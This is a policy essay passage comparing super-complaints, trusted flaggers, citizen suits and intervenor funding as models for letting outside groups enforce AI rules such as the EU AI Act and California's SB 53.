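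Ministers choose which bodies can make super-complaints. According to *Super-complaints guidance for bodies seeking designation as super-complainants*, a candidate must represent consumers' interests and meet published criteria, and Parliament can reject the designation. The best-known bodies are the consumer association Which? and the advice charity Citizens Advice, and both have professional staff. The bodies pay for their own research, and the regulator pays for the investigation.

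Rankin (2024), in *How Super-Complaints Have Shaped UK Legislation and Regulation*, credits the super-complaint system with exposing extra charges for paying by card, higher prices for loyal customers, and the mis-selling of payment protection insurance. Citizens Advice complained about the insurance in 2005, and the regulator opened a market study. Banks eventually repaid about £38 billion, but the repayments continued until 2019 and depended on further investigations, new rules and a court case that the banks lost. The complaint therefore deserves credit mainly for starting an official inquiry. Rankin's article, published on a consultancy's website, is about successes and doesn't show how often regulators declined to act.

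Parliament created similar rights for financial services, in the *Financial Services Act 2012*, and for online safety. Which? was already designated under several of these laws when it advised the government on the online safety right.

### Priority without pay

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can make an organisation a "trusted flagger" for particular kinds of illegal content, such as fraud or child abuse material. The organisation must show expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. Platforms must then process its notices first and without undue delay, though they still decide what to remove. By 6 November 2026 there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They range from child protection hotlines to private anti-piracy firms.

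HateAid, a German non-profit that helps victims of online abuse, needed eight months to gain the status and receives no money for it. HateAid's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) covers its first seven months, in which it reported 420 items, each checked first by at least one person with legal training. Platforms removed 271 of them (64.52%). They announced a decision on 72% of the notices and removed the content in 91% of those cases. They never answered 25% of the notices, even though the status gives HateAid a legal right to priority. HateAid doesn't compare these results with those of ordinary users, so it's unclear how much the status helped.

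Some obstacles are petty. TikTok allows 400 characters to explain why a post is illegal, and YouTube's form for trusted flaggers doesn't accept reports about comments. heise online's *Digital Services Act* describes how platforms responded to Germany's federation of consumer organisations, another trusted flagger. Facebook took seven days to react to a fraudulent advertiser that posed as an animal sanctuary close to bankruptcy and sold "handmade" cow shoes for €25 that cost €3 on Temu. AliExpress removed none of the three products the federation reported in 2025, including a toy banned throughout the EU. e-Enfance (2026), a French child-safety organisation, sorts platforms into six levels of compliance and places Meta and TikTok in the best one because they have portals where flaggers can track their notices.

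Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed people from seven trusted flaggers. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another described "working for free" while risking attacks on its evidence in court. One interviewee knew of organisations that hadn't applied because the role was unpaid. The sample is small, and organisations with complaints may have been keener to talk, but the interviewees described similar problems.

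The European Commission charges platforms for the cost of supervising them. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is a yearly account of those costs and fees. The EU could presumably use a similar fee to pay flaggers without letting any platform choose who gets the money.

### Suing in the government's place

Under the US Clean Water Act, a person whose interests are harmed by pollution can sue the polluter to enforce the law in the government's place. The citizen must first notify the polluter, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency, identifying the rule, the violation, the dates and the people responsible. The citizen must then wait 60 days, which gives the polluter time to comply and the authorities time to bring their own case. If the government is already prosecuting diligently, the citizen can't sue. Any penalties go to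 the US Treasury, but a citizen who wins can recover legal costs from the polluter.

Citizens sent about 550 notices of intent to sue each year under federal environmental laws between 1998 and 2003. The California State Water Resources Control Board reviewed 60 Clean Water Act notices and found that the suits mostly addressed violations it didn't have the staff to pursue and generally didn't interfere with its own work. The board called the sample limited, but it had little reason to favor people who were exposing gaps in its enforcement.

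Using notices of intent to sue, Gardner (2025) showed in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* that the presence of interest groups influences where suits occur, so a badly polluted river may attract no lawsuit if no organised group takes an interest in it.

### What AI law offers

Since August 2026, anyone who thinks a company has broken the EU AI Act has been able to complain to the national authority that polices AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. But the Act sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require the authority to publish its reasons. Unlike a British consumer body, a complainant could therefore wait years for a reply.

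The right is weaker still for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's. The Commission supervises these models, and the Act gives only companies that build products on someone else's model a formal right to complain to the AI Office. A watchdog can still write to the Office, or try to interest the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Approved consumer organisations have a stronger option, because a 2020 EU directive lets them sue over breaches of the Act that harm consumers collectively.

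The Act also created an Advisory Forum, in which companies, civil society and academics advise the Commission and national governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026 and elected two co-chairs to two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Members heard about the AI Office's enforcement work and discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents. The Forum gives civil society regular contact with officials, but it can only advise, and it doesn't handle complaints against particular companies.

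People inside AI companies have better protection than people outside. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, forbids retaliation against people who report what they learned through their work. It protects a company's volunteers and unpaid trainees as well as its employees. The authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. An outsider who finds the same breach by reading public documents has no such right to an answer.

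California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report dangers internally. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees if they win. However, SB 53 doesn't let private parties sue a developer for breaking its safety framework.

California's unfair competition law might offer a way round this, because it lets private plaintiffs sue over unlawful business practices. But plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. A watchdog that had only read a safety report would struggle to show such a loss, and a court might not accept a breach of SB 53 as the basis for a private suit at all.

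### One broken promise under two rules

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a published risk rating for every new model. The developer releases a model in March without one, much as the Midas Project says OpenAI did in 2026. Three volunteers notice and have their evidence ready by 1 April. At present they can only tell journalists or write to the attorney general.

Under a super-complaint rule, the volunteers would probably have to persuade a designated body to adopt their complaint. If the body did so on 1 April, the regulator would have to respond by 30 June. The regulator might ask the developer for its internal ratings and find that staff had assigned but not published them. It could then order publication, open a larger investigation, or explain why it considered the omission harmless. Even if the volunteers disliked the answer, they and every other developer would know how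 the regulator interpreted the promise.

The existing British rule would need some changes first. It covers the conduct of a single supplier, as *What are super-complaints?* (2015) explains, but the complaint must concern significant harm to consumers. A missing rating may not have harmed anyone yet, so an AI version would have to accept an apparent breach of a safety framework as sufficient grounds. The 90-day deadline would also do little good if the regulator lacked the power to demand documents or the specialists to read them.

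A citizen-suit rule would let the volunteers act without a designated body. On 1 April they would send notice to the developer and the attorney general, naming the promise, the model and the release date. The developer would have until 31 May to fix the violation. If it published the rating in May, the case would probably end there, because citizens generally can't sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are wholly in the past. The volunteers would get the rating without going to court, but nobody would pay for their time. If the attorney general sued instead, they couldn't bring their own suit.

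If neither happened, the volunteers could sue in June and demand the developer's internal records, which would show whether staff had rated the model and whether executives had decided to hide the result. The volunteers would first have to show that the missing rating harmed them, unless legislators had removed that requirement. Someone who swims in a polluted river can easily show harm, but it's hard to say whom a missing risk rating harms. The developer's lawyers could also demand the volunteers' own messages, as OpenAI did with the Midas Project in a different case. If the volunteers won, after perhaps two years, they would get a court order and recover their legal costs. If they lost, they would have to pay their own lawyers, unless the lawyers had agreed to work for free.

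For three people with jobs, a super-complaint is much better than a citizen suit because it carries little legal risk and gets them an answer they can quote by a definite date. A citizen suit is useful when the regulator won't act and the facts are hidden inside the company, but realistically only a group with lawyers and savings could bring one. A legislature could combine the two by letting a group sue only after the regulator had missed its deadline.

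### Costs, weak claims and professional claimants

The money to pay outsiders usually comes from the public. TURN's awards came to roughly $6 million a year, which Californian customers ultimately paid through their bills. TURN calculates that it saved them hundreds of millions of dollars over the same period. The PG&E decision makes its estimate believable, since the commission confirmed TURN's part in a cut many times larger than the awards. There is no comparable evidence for AI, where it would be difficult to decide what a group's work is worth because the disaster it worked to prevent might never have happened anyway.

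Insurers make a sharper complaint about a separate Californian programme for insurance prices. Consumer Watchdog received $1,427,280.80 from it in 2025, up from $643,530.15 the year before, according to Araullo's *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. In The Answer San Diego's *‘Rewarding delay:’ CA insurance ‘intervenor’ collected big fees in ‘25*, an insurers' representative calls the programme a "cash cow" and says the group wrote the law to benefit itself. One group's near-monopoly is a weakness whatever the quality of its work, though insurers would also prefer fewer challenges to their prices. The state's insurance commissioner has proposed changes to diversify the programme, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026).

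Payment can also attract weak cases. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes Clean Water Act suits over industrial stormwater in California as a recurring business for a few environmental groups and even fewer law firms. The US Justice Department once criticised three settlements negotiated by one firm that had brought over 150 such cases. It objected to vague allegations and direct payments to the plaintiffs, according to LLW's *How to Protect Yourself Against the “Environmental Ambulance Chaser”* (2020). LLW is a law firm writing for potential defendants, but the Justice Department did not share that interest.

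Nationally, however, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that only 18% of environmental citizen suits over 16 years were against private parties, and that challenges to major policies dominated. That makes widespread nuisance suits against businesses unlikely across the country, though a particular area of the law could still be abused. A similar law for AI would also have to deal with complaints written by chatbots, which have already overwhelmed the maintainers of curl. Super-complaint systems limit this problem by accepting complaints only from designated bodies. The EU lets regulators suspend trusted flaggers whose notices are inaccurate.

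Both filters give officials power over their critics. California's utilities commission pays only for arguments it accepts, so a group that needs the money has reason to avoid radical ones. TURN's 94% success rate could reflect good work, careful billing or a habit of asking for what the commission is likely to grant. None of the evidence shows that payment has softened TURN's positions. It helps that the money comes from utility bills rather than the commission's budget.

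Government agencies can also come to use a channel meant for outsiders. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek trusted flagger status. Frontex would also be able to ask national authorities to order removals. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the proposal withdrawn because they expect platforms to treat the agency's notices as orders. The Commission's own draft guidelines advise against giving the status to authorities that can issue removal orders.

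The best-supported complaint about these arrangements is that they favour professionals. A year of unpaid preparation followed by a long wait for reimbursement is easier for organisations with lawyers and reserves. EDF, an American environmental group that claims such awards, found that intervenor compensation improves the evidence before regulators, but that financial and procedural barriers still keep out many poorer communities. EU funding for consumer and union groups in standards work also goes to organisations with paid staff.

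AI would probably make this worse, because few groups have the necessary skills. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* describes a survey of civil society organisations around the world. Only 17% of respondents' organisations tried to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI, though about a third wanted to. Respondents blamed a lack of money and expertise, and 45% cited secrecy about where AI was in use. Small grants paid in advance would help newcomers more than larger awards paid two years later.

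Volunteers can still benefit without using these procedures themselves. About 85% of the items HateAid reported came from its work with victims, many of whom had found the content themselves. A designated AI body could take evidence from incident editors or the Human Line Project in the same way and handle the legal work. It would need to credit them and tell them what happened with their evidence, or they would be supplying free labour to another professional organisation. Volunteer testers would gain less, since none of the four arrangements would give them a safe harbour from legal action by an AI company.

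### Spending the money on regulators instead

Some campaigners would build up regulators' own capacity first. In a November 2026 open letter that Uuk describes, three AI policy non-profits, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for general-purpose models. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests.

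This is a strong argument, because paying a watchdog doesn't give it access to information. TURN could challenge PG&E's forecasts because California's utilities commission had made the company submit them. A grant would not have given the Midas Project access to OpenAI's internal records. The European Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards. For questions like these, another specialist at the AI Office would probably help more than another grant to an outside group.

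Auditors are a less convincing substitute. They can see inside a company, but those promised under the White House accord will work for the companies they audit. Public funding would reduce that conflict of interest, though auditors would still mostly answer questions that someone else chose.

Regulators also miss things and sometimes choose not to act. California's water officials had legal powers but too few staff to use them, and citizens filled part of the gap. A duty to answer serious complaints within 90 days would cost far less than an intervenor programme, and the AI Office could start with complaints from a few approved groups. The office would need some of the extra staff the open letter asks for to investigate complaints before replying.
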